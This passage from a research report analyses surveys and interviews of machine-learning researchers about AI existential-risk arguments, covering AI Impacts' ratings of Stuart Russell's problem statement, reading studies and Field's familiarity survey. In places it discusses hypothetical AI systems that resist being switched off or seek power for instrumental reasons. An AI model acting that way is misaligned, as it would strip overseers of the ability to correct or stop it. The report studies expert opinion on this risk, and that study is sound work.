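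Having heard of AI safety or alignment was weakly but fairly robustly linked to sympathy for the arguments. Familiarity may have persuaded people, or people inclined to worry may have sought out the field. Neither someone's expected date for general AI nor their sympathy for the arguments predicted whether the interview would have a lasting effect. If the interviews had mainly cleared up confusion, people who started out rejecting the arguments should have stood out in how often the effect lasted, but they didn't do so consistently. There was a hint that the interview had more effect on newcomers to the subject, but Gates found it hard to tell.

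### Which texts researchers liked

Explaining the argument in an interview takes about an hour of a trained interviewer's time, so Gates and Collin Burns tried written texts and recorded talks instead. They published the results in December 2022 as *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*. They recruited about 28 randomly selected authors from the 2021 NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR conferences, who all went through the same eight pieces in the same order, which took about three and a half hours. They scored each piece from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. The table ranks the pieces by the three scores combined.

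| Overall rank | Piece | Place in the reading order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jacob Steinhardt, opening posts of a series on how larger AI systems differ in kind from smaller ones | 2nd block |
| 2 | Gates, talk on the interviews | 6th |
| 3 | Sam Bowman, on why language-processing researchers should engage with AI safety | 1st |
| 4 | John Schulman, on frequent arguments about alignment | 7th |
| 5 | Stuart Russell, *Of myths and moonshine* | 1st |
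| 6 | Paul Christiano, talk surveying alignment research | 5th |
| 7 | Ajeya Cotra, on why deep learning could make alignment hard | 4th |
| 8 | Joseph Carlsmith, talk on power-seeking AI | 3rd |

Gates and Burns treated second and third place as a tie, and fourth and fifth as another. They concluded that the researchers preferred pieces aimed at a machine-learning audience, which tended to be technical and written by people in the field. The lowest-ranked pieces were popular among effective altruists, and Gates and Burns thought them excellent. In written comments, the readers repeatedly asked to hear from AI researchers and to see empirical evidence. They disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on fear or existential risk, and wanted the pieces to be "realistic" instead of "speculative".

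The order at the top of the list is uncertain. On liking alone, Steinhardt's piece averaged 5.7 and Gates's 5.4, each with a standard error of 0.2. One commenter calculated that if the two pieces were equally popular, chance would produce a gap at least that big about 29% of the time. That calculation assumes that different people rated each piece, but the same readers rated both, so the true figure could be higher or lower. The difference between the top and the bottom of the list is probably more reliable than the order of any two adjacent pieces.

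### Different style or different claims

The eight pieces make different claims, so these results don't show that researchers reject the risk argument because they have met it in an off-putting form, and that a good technical version would therefore remove much of the disagreement. Several commenters on *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* pointed out that Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about existential risk. A researcher can like the posts and agree with them entirely but still think the argument for catastrophe is wrong. One commenter guessed that a typical reader of Steinhardt would carry on with their career unaffected, whereas someone who watched Gates's talk would at least know the basic arguments. Gates agreed that the pieces differed in content as well as presentation, and said there was no data on what researchers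 thought after reading each one.

Russell's essay contains the core of the argument, so readers' reactions to it partly separate the effect of content from that of style. They agreed with it about as much as with Bowman and Schulman, and more than with Cotra or Carlsmith, so the core idea about mismatched objectives and instrumental incentives didn't especially put them off. Carlsmith goes much further, through a chain of premises to existential catastrophe, and we would expect people who follow the reasoning but doubt the later premises to agree with his talk less. But readers may also have favored Russell because he is a famous AI researcher and his essay is only a few pages long, whereas Carlsmith is a philosopher giving a long talk. They could see who had written each piece, and they had read Russell first.

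It is just as hard to tell whether the complaints about the texts are objections to the presentation or to the claim. Wanting to hear from someone in the field is mostly a complaint about who wrote the text. Readers who disliked the focus on existential risk were mostly objecting to the claim, though they could also have disliked the tone. "Speculative" may be a comment on the writing or a reason to give a premise a low probability. Someone who asks for empirical evidence may understand the premise well and think that nobody has supported it.

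An experiment could separate these by giving different groups of researchers the same argument in two styles, or under two names. A commenter proposed swapping the authors' names, so that readers would think a respected machine-learning researcher had written Cotra's essay. Gates thought that status did matter, but that the team probably lacked the money and the access to researchers to test it. Another commenter suggested asking readers how much the piece had changed their minds, instead of whether they agreed with it. The study also didn't test whether readers could restate the argument afterwards, so a high score doesn't show how well they understood it.

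Some commenters objected to the project itself. One had skimmed the readers' comments on the pieces and thought many readers already knew the basic ideas and rejected them for reasons nobody had elicited. This commenter thought Gates and Burns risked assuming that the arguments were correct and only the framing needed work. Another worried about choosing arguments because they are persuasive rather than because they are true. This is a practical problem as well as a moral one, because the easiest way to make a text about AI risk more agreeable is to leave out the premises people dispute.

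### Studies that measured beliefs before and after

A brief search found no controlled studies from 2024 to 2026 that measured the beliefs of AI researchers or technical students before and after they heard the argument, though some may exist. The closest match was *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reports a survey at a public book talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Before and after the event, the audience answered questions about how large they thought the existential risk from AI was, how confident they were and how much priority the world should give to reducing it. Unlike Gates's interviews, the survey therefore didn't rely on people remembering what they used to think.

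The survey is also limited because its audience was made up of members of the public at Harvard who had chosen to attend a talk on the subject, not a sample of AI researchers. Everyone attended the same event, so there was no comparison group, and answers given that day can't show whether any change in views lasted.

The survey compares how much views shifted among people who already knew the topic and people who didn't. If unfamiliarity were the main source of disagreement, newcomers should move further than people who already knew the argument, and end up closer to them. But newcomers might also move further because they had no settled opinion to defend, or because they had just spent an hour or so listening to one side. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to measure views again some months later and check that the people who moved could explain why a system with a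 harmless-sounding goal might resist being switched off.

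## Survey answers to Stuart Russell's statement of the problem

Gates and Burns had about 28 researchers read all of Russell's essay. AI Impacts has shown a few lines of it to many more researchers as part of a long survey about the future of AI. These respondents rate the problem described in the passage. They have no friendly interviewer to please, but they also aren't asked for their reasons.

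### Four rounds since 2016

Katja Grace, who leads the project, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that she ran the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Each time, her team wrote to people who had recently published at leading AI venues. At first the venues were only NeurIPS and ICML, the two conferences from which Gates later drew interviewees. In 2023 the team added three more conferences and a journal.

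For the 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) collected about 21,800 names from papers published the year before. They found email addresses for 20,066 of them, of which about 1,600 did not work. They offered everyone $50 to respond, after a pilot showed that this reward brought in many more replies. In total, 2,778 people responded, or 15% of those with working addresses.

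The latest round took place in December 2024. According to the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies. It then removed replies from people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. AI Impacts published the results in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, so they describe what researchers thought almost two years earlier.

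| Round | Whom AI Impacts invited | Respondents | Year by which HLMI has a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | A random half of the previous year's authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 738 | 2060 |
| 2023 | The previous year's authors at six venues | 2,778 | 2047 |
| December 2024 | The previous year's authors at six venues | 1,580 | 2042 |

The dates in the last column combine the forecasts of everyone who answered one version of the question about HLMI. AI Impacts keeps the survey short by giving most questions to a random subset of respondents, so fewer people rated Russell's problem than readers might assume from the table.

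### The passage and the three ratings

AI Impacts introduces the passage as Russell's summary of an argument for why highly advanced AI "might pose a risk". The passage makes points about values, self-preservation and neglected variables, then ends with the genie in the lamp, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas, old stories about getting what you asked for instead of what you wanted. Three multiple-choice questions follow.

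| Question | Answers offered | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Does the argument point at an important problem? | No, not a real problem; no, not an important problem; yes, moderately important; yes, very important; yes, among the most important in the field | 2016: about two thirds said at least moderately important. 2023: 41% said very important and another 13% said among the most important |
| How valuable is it to work on this problem today, compared with other problems in AI? | Much less; less; as valuable; more; much more | 2016: about a third said at least as valuable. 2023: respondents did not generally think it more valuable |
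| How hard is it, compared with other problems in AI? | Much easier; easier; as hard; harder; much harder | 2023: 36% said harder and another 21% said much harder |

The 2016 and 2023 figures for the importance question can't be used to identify a trend, because only the 2016 figure includes respondents who chose "moderately important".

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes almost all of that year's questions as identical to those of 2016 and 2022, but the label for this problem in the published results has changed. In 2016 AI Impacts wrote about "the AI risk problem described by Stuart Russell", and in 2024 Grace and colleagues reported how many respondents thought "the alignment problem" very important. Since the question did not use that term, respondents rated whatever problem they thought the passage described, which might be broader or narrower than the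 alignment problem as a safety researcher understands it.

In these three questions, AI Impacts does not ask whether Russell's argument is correct, though in the same survey it does ask that about the intelligence explosion argument. This is the argument that once AI systems do nearly all research, they will speed up progress in AI, and that within five years this loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster. Respondents gave the probability that the argument is "broadly correct". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in 2016, 29% thought this likely or quite likely and 50% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely.

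Nobody knows how researchers would have rated Russell's argument on that scale. A researcher who gives it a 20% chance of being right could still call the problem very important, because even that chance of building powerful systems that work against people is worrying. Another might think the reasoning about self-preservation is wrong but still draws attention to a real difficulty with objectives. Both would count in the survey as seeing an important problem.

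### Important, but not what researchers would work on

The 2016 answers look odd together because about two thirds of respondents thought the problem at least moderately important, but only about a third thought it at least as valuable to work on as other problems. If the same people answered both questions, at least about a third of them must have thought the problem at least moderately important but less valuable to work on than other problems (67% + 67% − 100% = 34%).

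These people may have a coherent reason for their answers. The value question asks about work "today", and in 2016 the combined forecast put HLMI 45 years away. Someone who expects HLMI to take that long may think, as some of Gates's interviewees did, that it is too early to work on the safety of machines whose design is unknown.

If distance were the main reason, the value ratings should rise as the expected date gets closer. By 2023 the expected date had moved to 2047, and respondents still didn't generally think work on Russell's problem was more valuable than other work. This is weak evidence against the explanation, because many people could have moved from "less valuable" to "as valuable" since 2016, which would be a considerable change, and the general finding would still hold.

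Other respondents may think the problem too hard to make progress on. In 2023, more than half of respondents rated it harder than other problems, and extra effort achieves little if nobody knows where to begin. The difficulty may also have lowered the importance ratings. *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, a commentary on the results, called it crazy not to place the problem among the most important in the field. One reply quoted a remark, usually credited to the mathematician Richard Hamming, that a problem is important because you have "a reasonable attack" on it, regardless of its consequences.

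A researcher who uses "important" in Hamming's sense could believe that misaligned AI may well kill everyone and still answer "not an important problem". Another with the same beliefs about AI, but who uses the word differently, would choose "among the most important". Their answers differ because of the wording of the question rather than any misunderstanding of the argument or disagreement about the risk.

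Respondents may also expect the problem to be solved anyway, as many of Gates's interviewees did. They could then say, without contradicting themselves, that the problem is real and important but that additional work on it has little value. The survey has no answer option for this view, so it would show up only as a low rating of the value of that work.

Respondents also had to compare the problem with "other problems in AI", which for most of them include the problems they have spent years on. "Valuable" may mean valuable to science, to the public or to a career. This fits Gates's interviews, in which accepting the alignment argument made little difference to whether people wanted to work on alignment.

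Researchers who give this problem a low rating may still value safety research. In 2016 nearly half of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. The figure was 70% in 2023, and Portfolio reports 72% for the 2024 round. The survey defines safety research broadly enough to include making algorithms easier to interpret, formal verification and policy work on sharing the benefits of AI, so a researcher can want much more of it without caring about Russell's problem in particular.

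### From an important problem to human extinction

AI Impacts cited the two-thirds figure in 2016 as evidence of "broad support among ML researchers for the premises and conclusions of AI safety arguments". Critics object that calling a problem important is very different from accepting that it could cause an existential catastrophe. The wording of the passage supports the critics, since it stops well short of describing a catastrophe. A researcher whose recommendation system has learned to promote outrage might recognize Russell's problem and rate it very important without thinking of extinction.

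Other answers suggest that researchers accept some parts of the argument much more readily than others. In 2023 AI Impacts asked researchers how likely each of eleven traits was to appear in at least some of the most advanced AI systems of 2043. About 82% thought it likely or very likely that at least some of these systems would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals. Only "take actions to attain power" had a median answer below an even chance.

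Finding unexpected solutions is close to Russell's point about extremes, and attaining power is close to his point about instrumental incentives. The traits question separates these two claims, which the importance question combines into one rating. The comparison is imperfect because the traits question was about 2043, which was earlier than most respondents expected HLMI, and because "attain power" sounds more sinister than acquiring "physical and computational resources". Still, a typical respondent in 2023 seems to have been more confident that AI systems would find unexpected solutions than that any would seek power.

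AI Impacts' main answer to the objection is that it also asks about extinction directly. In 2016 it asked only through a question on the long-run effects of HLMI, where the worst of five outcomes was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median probability for that outcome was 5%. Later rounds added questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and each respondent saw only one version. This wording is close to what this report means by existential catastrophe, though it doesn't specify how severe the disempowerment has to be.

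| What the question asked about | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing this outcome | Mean 15.7%, median 5% (149 people) | Mean 16.2%, median 5% (1,321 people) |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing it | Mean 20.5%, median 10% (162 people) | Mean 19.4%, median 10% (661 people) |
| Future AI advances causing it within the next 100 years | Not asked | Mean 14.4%, median 5% (655 people) |

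Given these answers, at least some of the people who call Russell's problem important are probably thinking about more than recommendation systems. Depending on the version of the question, 41% to 51% of the 2023 respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. Grace and colleagues note that the medians are close to those for the broader question about HLMI, which suggests that people who gave some probability to "extremely bad" outcomes mostly had extinction or something similar in mind.

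The estimates in the second row should not be higher than those in the first, because any catastrophe caused by people's inability to control advanced AI is also a catastrophe caused by AI advances. Yet the group that read about loss of control gave higher estimates in both years. In 2023 the means differ by 3.2 percentage points. If the two groups had the same true average, a gap that large would appear by chance in fewer than one in a hundred surveys. Naming a way the catastrophe could happen apparently made it seem more likely, as a vivid description often does. The gap also suggests that many respondents did not have a settled view of the risk.

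For the 2024 round, Portfolio gives a mean of 18.3% and a median of 10% for the general question. The median had doubled in a year, but the mean had risen by only about two points. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a fairly small share of respondents change their answers. With all three versions combined, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%.

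A respondent might reject everything in Russell's statement and still give a high estimate of extinction, such as 10%, because "future AI advances" could include a terrorist who uses AI to design a virus, or two governments that let AI systems start a nuclear war. The question about losing control comes closer to the risk argument, but people could lose control of a system for reasons unrelated to instrumental incentives.

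### Who answered, and how much they had thought about it

The response rates were low, at 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024, and people who worry about AI may have been more willing to spend time on a survey about its future. Grace and colleagues reply that such rates are normal for large surveys of experts, but a normal rate can still produce a biased sample. They cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26% and the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10%.

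Grace and colleagues' other replies to the concern about response bias are better. The invitations described the survey only vaguely, so people couldn't easily decide whether to take part based on their opinions about AI risk. The $50 payment also gave unworried researchers a reason to answer. The team looked for signs of response bias in several ways and found none that would change the results much.

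The objection can't be dismissed with arithmetic here, although it could be for Gates's follow-up email, which nearly everyone answered. Suppose everyone AI Impacts invited in 2023 would have seen Russell's statement, and 15% replied. If everyone who didn't reply had thought the problem less than very important, the share choosing one of the top two answers would fall from 54% to about 8%. If they had all chosen one of those answers, it would rise to about 93%. Neither extreme is at all likely, but relying on a figure near 54% means assuming that the people who didn't reply are fairly similar to those who did.

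The six venues mainly publish technical work, so researchers who study the ethics and social effects of AI are mostly missing from the survey, unless they also write technical papers. Some of these researchers are well-known critics of the attention paid to existential risk. In the forum discussion *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, one participant replied to doubts about the respondents' expertise that the aim had been to survey machine-learning researchers. This is a good reply as long as people describe the results as the views of machine-learning researchers, but it doesn't justify headlines about what "AI experts" believe.

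Adding four venues in 2023 made little difference where Grace and colleagues checked. Respondents from NeurIPS and ICML had very similar opinions to the full sample. But the new venues were also technical, so the comparison is weak evidence of how ethics researchers would have answered. People at the companies building the most advanced systems are probably underrepresented too. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts acknowledges this and attributes it to those companies publishing less at the six venues.

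Critics also say that a specialist in image compression, for example, has no particular insight into whether AI will end humanity. Grace and colleagues largely agree. They call their respondents experts in AI rather than in forecasting, and warn against treating the answers as a reliable guide to the truth. A participant in the forum discussion noted that, according to the preprint, very few respondents had thought at length about the long-term effects of AI.

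This is a serious weakness if the survey is meant to estimate the risk. It matters less if the aim is to learn how working researchers react to the argument, because a representative sample will include many who have hardly considered it. But an answer of "very important" will often be a first impression.

Respondents who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher probabilities of extinction. As with the similar link in Gates's interviews, learning about the subject may have made people more worried, or people who were already worried may have been more likely to look into it.

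### How much the wording matters

Grace complains in the FAQ that misunderstandings about the survey have led people to underestimate how robust its methods are. She suggests that her terse write-up in 2022 may be partly to blame. The survey provides the strongest evidence that wording matters.

AI Impacts asks some respondents when machines will beat humans at every task (the HLMI question) and others when machines will do so in every occupation. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the dates should be close. In 2023 the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition* objected that this contrast makes no sense. Grace and colleagues also found it surprising and said they didn't know the cause. Respondents may have ignored the instruction to consider what is feasible rather than what employers will adopt, or thinking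 first about specific jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, may have led those asked about occupations to give later dates.

The forecasts also depended on the form of the answer. Some respondents gave the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing, while others gave the probability that it would exist by certain years. The 50% point was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second group's.

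Grace and colleagues cite a still more extreme case, in which Karger and colleagues asked college graduates in different ways to estimate the existential risk from AI and got answers that differed by a factor of almost a million. People who first saw the odds of some rare events gave much lower estimates. Grace and colleagues suggest that AI researchers' quantitative training may protect them from so large an effect. They add that respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates, so further examples of this kind would be unlikely to lower the estimates drastically. This second argument isn't very convincing, because a person can think about AI for years without comparing its dangers with the odds of a rare event such as being struck by lightning.

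AI Impacts can point out that its different questions about extinction all had medians of 5% or 10%. This shows that the estimates don't depend much on a phrase such as "within the next 100 years". However, all the versions ask for a percentage without giving examples of rare events. If that format inflates the estimates, it will inflate all of them, and they will still agree with one another.

Russell's question avoids this problem because it doesn't require probabilities, but it has a few others. Respondents learn that the argument comes from Russell, whose textbook many of them will have studied. Three of the five answers begin with "yes", and "moderately important" is the middle option, so undecided respondents who choose it add to the two thirds. (This can't explain why so few people in 2016 thought the work valuable, because the middle option there, "as valuable as other problems",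 also counts towards the higher figure.) Researchers could hide Russell's name from half the respondents, or leave out the genie and King Midas, and measure how much the ratings change. AI Impacts already randomizes the wording of other questions, so this would be easy to do.

### What researchers name without a prompt

A survey from University College London instead asked researchers an open question about what concerned them most, without giving them an argument to rate. Portfolio reports that only 3% of more than 4,000 researchers named existential risk as their main concern. It adds that this doesn't refute AI Impacts' findings, because the two surveys used different samples and methods.

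The 3% and the 54% who called Russell's problem at least very important can both be accurate, because someone can be in the second group without being in the first. Suppose Priya works on speech synthesis and thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will eventually cause human extinction. She also thinks it almost certain that criminals will use cloned voices to rob people this year, perhaps with the help of her own research. She would probably say fraud if University College London asked what worries her most, but she might well call Russell's problem very important if AI Impacts showed her his statement.

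People answering an open question have to choose among all their worries, and they are likely to choose one that is close, probable and connected with their work. They may also forget some. A researcher who was disturbed by reading about misaligned AI last year may not think of it while filling in a form. The 3% figure is therefore probably much lower than the share of researchers who take existential risk seriously. It is better evidence that few of them think about the subject from day to day.

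Asking respondents to rate a passage has the opposite weakness. They are given an idea that is already described as a risk and attached to a respected name, and they can easily agree, because they can call this problem very important and say the same about a dozen others. Some of them would never have thought of the problem themselves and will have forgotten about it by the next day.

Another AI Impacts question falls between the two. Respondents see a list of worrying scenarios and rate how much concern each deserves over the next thirty years. They don't have to remember the scenarios or choose between them, but they do see misaligned AI next to other dangers. In the 2024 round, according to Portfolio, 83% thought that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 77% for large-scale manipulation of public opinion and 46% for a powerful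 AI with badly set goals.

Nearly half of the respondents took something like Russell's problem seriously even when considering more familiar dangers, but far more were concerned about false information. Few people with these priorities would name misaligned AI if they could name only one concern. This explains much of the gap between the surveys, even if no one changed their mind or misunderstood a question.

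An open question can't separate researchers who have considered the risk argument and rejected it from those who have never come across it, because both will leave it out of their answers. Skeptics sometimes use the 3% as a sign that researchers have rejected the argument, but people who worry about AI could just as easily read it as a sign that researchers haven't heard it.

### What the ratings reveal about understanding

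The survey gave respondents a fair statement of Russell's problem, so they had less excuse for rejecting the version shown in films than someone who had only seen a newspaper headline. Only about a third of the 2016 respondents answered that the problem was unreal or unimportant. Machine-learning researchers therefore did not generally consider the idea nonsense, even when they expected HLMI to be 45 years away.

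But the survey doesn't ask respondents to put the argument in their own words, so the answer "not a real problem" could reflect either misunderstanding or disagreement. The passage is easy to misread because Russell writes that a capable system "will prefer to ensure its own continued existence" and adds only at the end of the sentence that this is for the sake of its task. A hurried reader could think he means that machines will want to live, and find the idea silly. A more careful reader might disagree with him because they expect engineers to put limits on every variable that matters.

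The people who answer "very important" are just as mixed, since some may have read the passage as a familiar complaint about badly specified software. Gates could ask them a follow-up question, but AI Impacts has only their ratings.

Another multiple-choice question would help show how much of the spread in the ratings comes from misreading this step. AI Impacts could ask why, according to the passage, the system would try to keep running, and offer answers such as "it has become conscious", "its designers told it to survive" and "it can't finish its task if it is switched off". If the people who chose the last answer disagreed about the importance of the problem as widely as everyone else, misreading could explain little of the spread, but if they mostly agreed with one another, it might explain a lot.

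## Surveys of what people know about the argument

AI Impacts has not tested whether its respondents understand Russell's statement, but in 2016 it asked them how confused other people were. Field later asked AI experts how much they knew about AI safety. Other surveys cover people who work on AI risk for a living, whose disagreements are especially useful evidence because they have almost certainly encountered the argument.

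### What researchers called misunderstandings

AI Impacts asked its 2016 respondents how far misunderstandings of AI research explain people's concerns about AI risk, then asked them to describe the most important misunderstandings. Of the 118 people who responded, 74 described at least one. One person sorted these answers into categories and another checked the sorting. The counts add up to 102 because some answers fell into more than one category. The table groups the categories by how they relate to the risk argument.

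| Relation to the risk argument | Categories and number of answers | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes about how close general AI is | Underestimating the distance to it at the present rate (13); overestimating the state of the art (10); underestimating the distance to generality and open-ended tasks (9); overestimating the distance to strong AI (2) | 34 |
| Disputes about what AI will do | Thinking AI will control us or be in conflict with us (11); expecting humans to become obsolete (7); expecting sudden or surprising events (5); underestimating systemic social risks (2) | 25 |
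| Claims the argument does not make | Expecting AI to be human-like or sentient (6); thinking AI will go outside its programming (5) | 11 |
| Complaints about where people get their ideas | Fiction (7); poor reporting (5) | 12 |
| Too vague to place | Wrongly equating intelligence with something else (4); other ignorance of AI (4); other (12) | 20 |

Only 11 of the 102 clearly involve misreadings. Russell set consciousness aside, and he worried about a system that follows its programming too well. Respondents who listed these mistakes were right that they are mistakes, but a respondent who wrongly thinks the whole case for concern depends on machines breaking out of their programming would have written the same thing.

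The largest group is about timing. The risk argument doesn't give a date, so someone who overrated the image classifiers of 2016 had a fact wrong but could still follow every step. How far away general AI is "at this rate" is a forecast, and the combined forecast of AI Impacts' respondents has since moved 19 years earlier, to 2042. A layman who said in 2016 that such machines might arrive in the early 2040s could have been accused of misunderstanding the field, but would now be close to the respondents' combined forecast.

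The 11 answers about control and conflict nearly state the argument's conclusion. A respondent who calls a conclusion a misunderstanding without explaining which step of the argument fails is only rejecting it.

The question was one-sided, since it covered only misunderstandings that make people worried, not ones that make them calm. It also didn't specify who "people" were, so a respondent who was thinking of newspaper readers may have had no complaint about Russell.

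### Researchers' ideas about their colleagues

AI Impacts also asked respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI will exist. More than half answered "not much", even though the forecasts varied widely. On average, respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it in 74.

This may help explain why researchers labeled so many disputes about timing as misunderstandings. Plenty of researchers would have said that HLMI was 30 years away, but someone who expects it in 74 years, and assumes that most of the field agrees, will probably think that anyone who says 30 doesn't know the field.

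"Not much" doesn't specify an amount, though. In one version of the HLMI question, the median answers were a 10% chance within 15 years and 90% within 100. A person that uncertain could reasonably regard forecasts of 40 and 70 years as much the same.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the University College London survey, with answers from the summer of 2024, more researchers named the public's poor understanding of AI (5.4%) or hype (5.1%) as their main worry than named existential risk (3%). One respondent worried that people fail to see that current AI is "a fancy description of various statistical methods". This respondent may never have considered what a very good statistical method might do with a bad objective, or may have considered it and expect such methods to stay weak. Another 4% named alignment and control, which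 the team counted separately, so the 3% leaves out some people whose main worry is close to the risk argument.

O'Donovan and colleagues are wary of explaining disagreement by ignorance. They note that scientists have often attributed public mistrust of a new technology to misunderstanding, an explanation that social research has found flawed. They compared the AI researchers they surveyed with the British public, using a 2023 survey by the Office for National Statistics. Both groups picked the same top three harms from a list: disinformation, use of data without consent and cybercrime. Knowing far more about AI apparently made little difference to which of the listed harms people thought most likely. The groups differed much more on the overall balance, with 28% of the public and 9% of the researchers thinking that the risks outweigh the benefits.

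### What Field's experts knew

Field measured familiarity directly. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, along with about 100 PhD students and a few LinkedIn contacts. About 10% replied. Of those who gave their occupation, 66% were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked in AI safety. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the Cambridge ERA:AI fellowship. Field was a fellow there, and the fellowship funded the survey.

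Respondents rated how well they knew four concepts from machine learning and four from AI safety. The table shows how many had never heard of each concept or had only heard of it.

| Concept | Meaning | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning algorithms | Methods by which computers learn from data | 0% |
| Logistic regression | A simple method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome | 2% |
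| Empirical risk minimization | Choosing the model with the smallest average error on the training data | 43% |
| Markov random fields | A way to represent which variables depend on one another | 41% |
| AI alignment problem | Getting AI systems to pursue human values and interests | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Ways to supervise AI systems as they become more capable than people | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | Instrumental incentives, in this report's terms | 63% |
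| Coherent extrapolated volition | A proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% |

Field writes in his abstract that only 21% of the experts "had heard of" instrumental convergence, but in his results, 21% is the share who knew it well or knew a fair amount about it. Since 63% were unfamiliar with it, another 16% must have known a little, so at least 37% had heard of it.

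Field then asked respondents to rate nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). He had Claude, a large language model, extract the main objections and counterarguments from 42 of Gates's interviews, and he based the statements on the top nine.

| Statement, shortened | Agreed | Average: safety researchers | Average: academics | Average: industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
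| Some AIs may have welfare we should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will spontaneously emerge | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
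| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field emphasizes the last figure, which he gives as 78% in the abstract. It supports the risk argument less than it appears to, partly because "catastrophic" covers much more than existential catastrophe. Also, if the same people rated both statements, at least 20% agreed both that researchers should be concerned and that the risks are overstated (77% + 43% − 100%). These views are consistent, because a person can think newspapers exaggerate a danger and still want engineers to take it seriously.

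Field concludes that experts fall into two clusters. People with the "controllable tool" view tend to agree that AIs will be tools, that we can turn them off and that the risks are overstated, and they want AGI sooner. People with the "uncontrollable agent" view expect AIs to have self-preservation drives and think researchers should worry. Consistent with this, experts who wanted AGI soon rated the statement that we can turn AIs off at 3.4 on average, while those who never wanted AGI rated it at 1.8.

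Field based the clusters on correlations between answers, which don't show that people fall into two types. Tall people tend to have large feet and long arms, but most people are close to average height. Field's experts may likewise be spread along a single scale from relaxed to worried, with many near the middle. The averages for academics, most of which are close to 3, are consistent with both possibilities.

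### Whether unfamiliarity explains the skepticism

Field found that the people who knew least about safety concepts were also the least concerned, and he suggests that skepticism comes mainly from unfamiliarity. But the link is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which means that familiarity accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in the answers. Of those who knew the concept, 29% thought that AIs will be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the others. If about 23 people knew it, that is a difference of about three people. The gap was larger for scalable oversight, where 15% of those who knew the concept agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

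A few safety researchers could have produced much of the correlation. Their averages are all multiples of one-seventh (1.57 is 11/7, for example), which suggests that there were only seven of them. They were far less likely than the others to think the risks overstated, and they presumably knew the terms. If all seven knew instrumental convergence either "a fair amount" or "well", and familiarity was unrelated to opinion among everyone else, the full sample would still show a correlation of roughly −0.15 to −0.23. Field's result would then reflect only that people on an AI safety fellowship know the terms and worry about AI.

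The link between familiarity and concern is probably real, since Grace and colleagues found a similar one in their much larger sample. But neither survey can show whether familiarity causes concern or the other way round.

The most concerned respondents in Field's survey were slightly less familiar with the machine-learning concepts. A skeptic could use Field's reasoning to draw the opposite conclusion, that people worry about AI because they don't know how machine learning works. Anyone who rejects that conclusion needs a separate reason to accept Field's.

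People can also know an idea without knowing its name. "Empirical risk minimization" means reducing a model's average error on the training data, which nearly everyone who trains a neural network tries to do, yet 43% of these experts were unfamiliar with the term. Similarly, if the same people answered both questions, at least 14% were unfamiliar with "instrumental convergence" but agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge (63% + 51% − 100%).

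That statement is the closest of the nine to instrumental incentives, and it is among the statements on which safety researchers and academics differ least (3.71 and 3.35, respectively). If researchers were skeptical because they didn't know this idea, the two groups should differ widely here. The wording may have hidden some of the difference, because someone who understands Russell's reasoning well might reject the word "spontaneously".

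The groups are much further apart on whether existing methods can produce AGI, at 3.57 and 2.40. Knowing more safety terms wouldn't settle that question. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Many skeptics therefore have a reason for their view that is unrelated to instrumental incentives.

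Field also ran a small experiment, which tests his suggestion better than the correlations do. He randomly assigned each respondent one of four short readings and asked for the same nine ratings before and after it. Three of the readings were Russell's *Of myths and moonshine*, an excerpt from Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which warns about several technologies, and an excerpt from *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of the near future. The fourth, included for comparison, was a WIRED article about preventing misuse of AI that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk.

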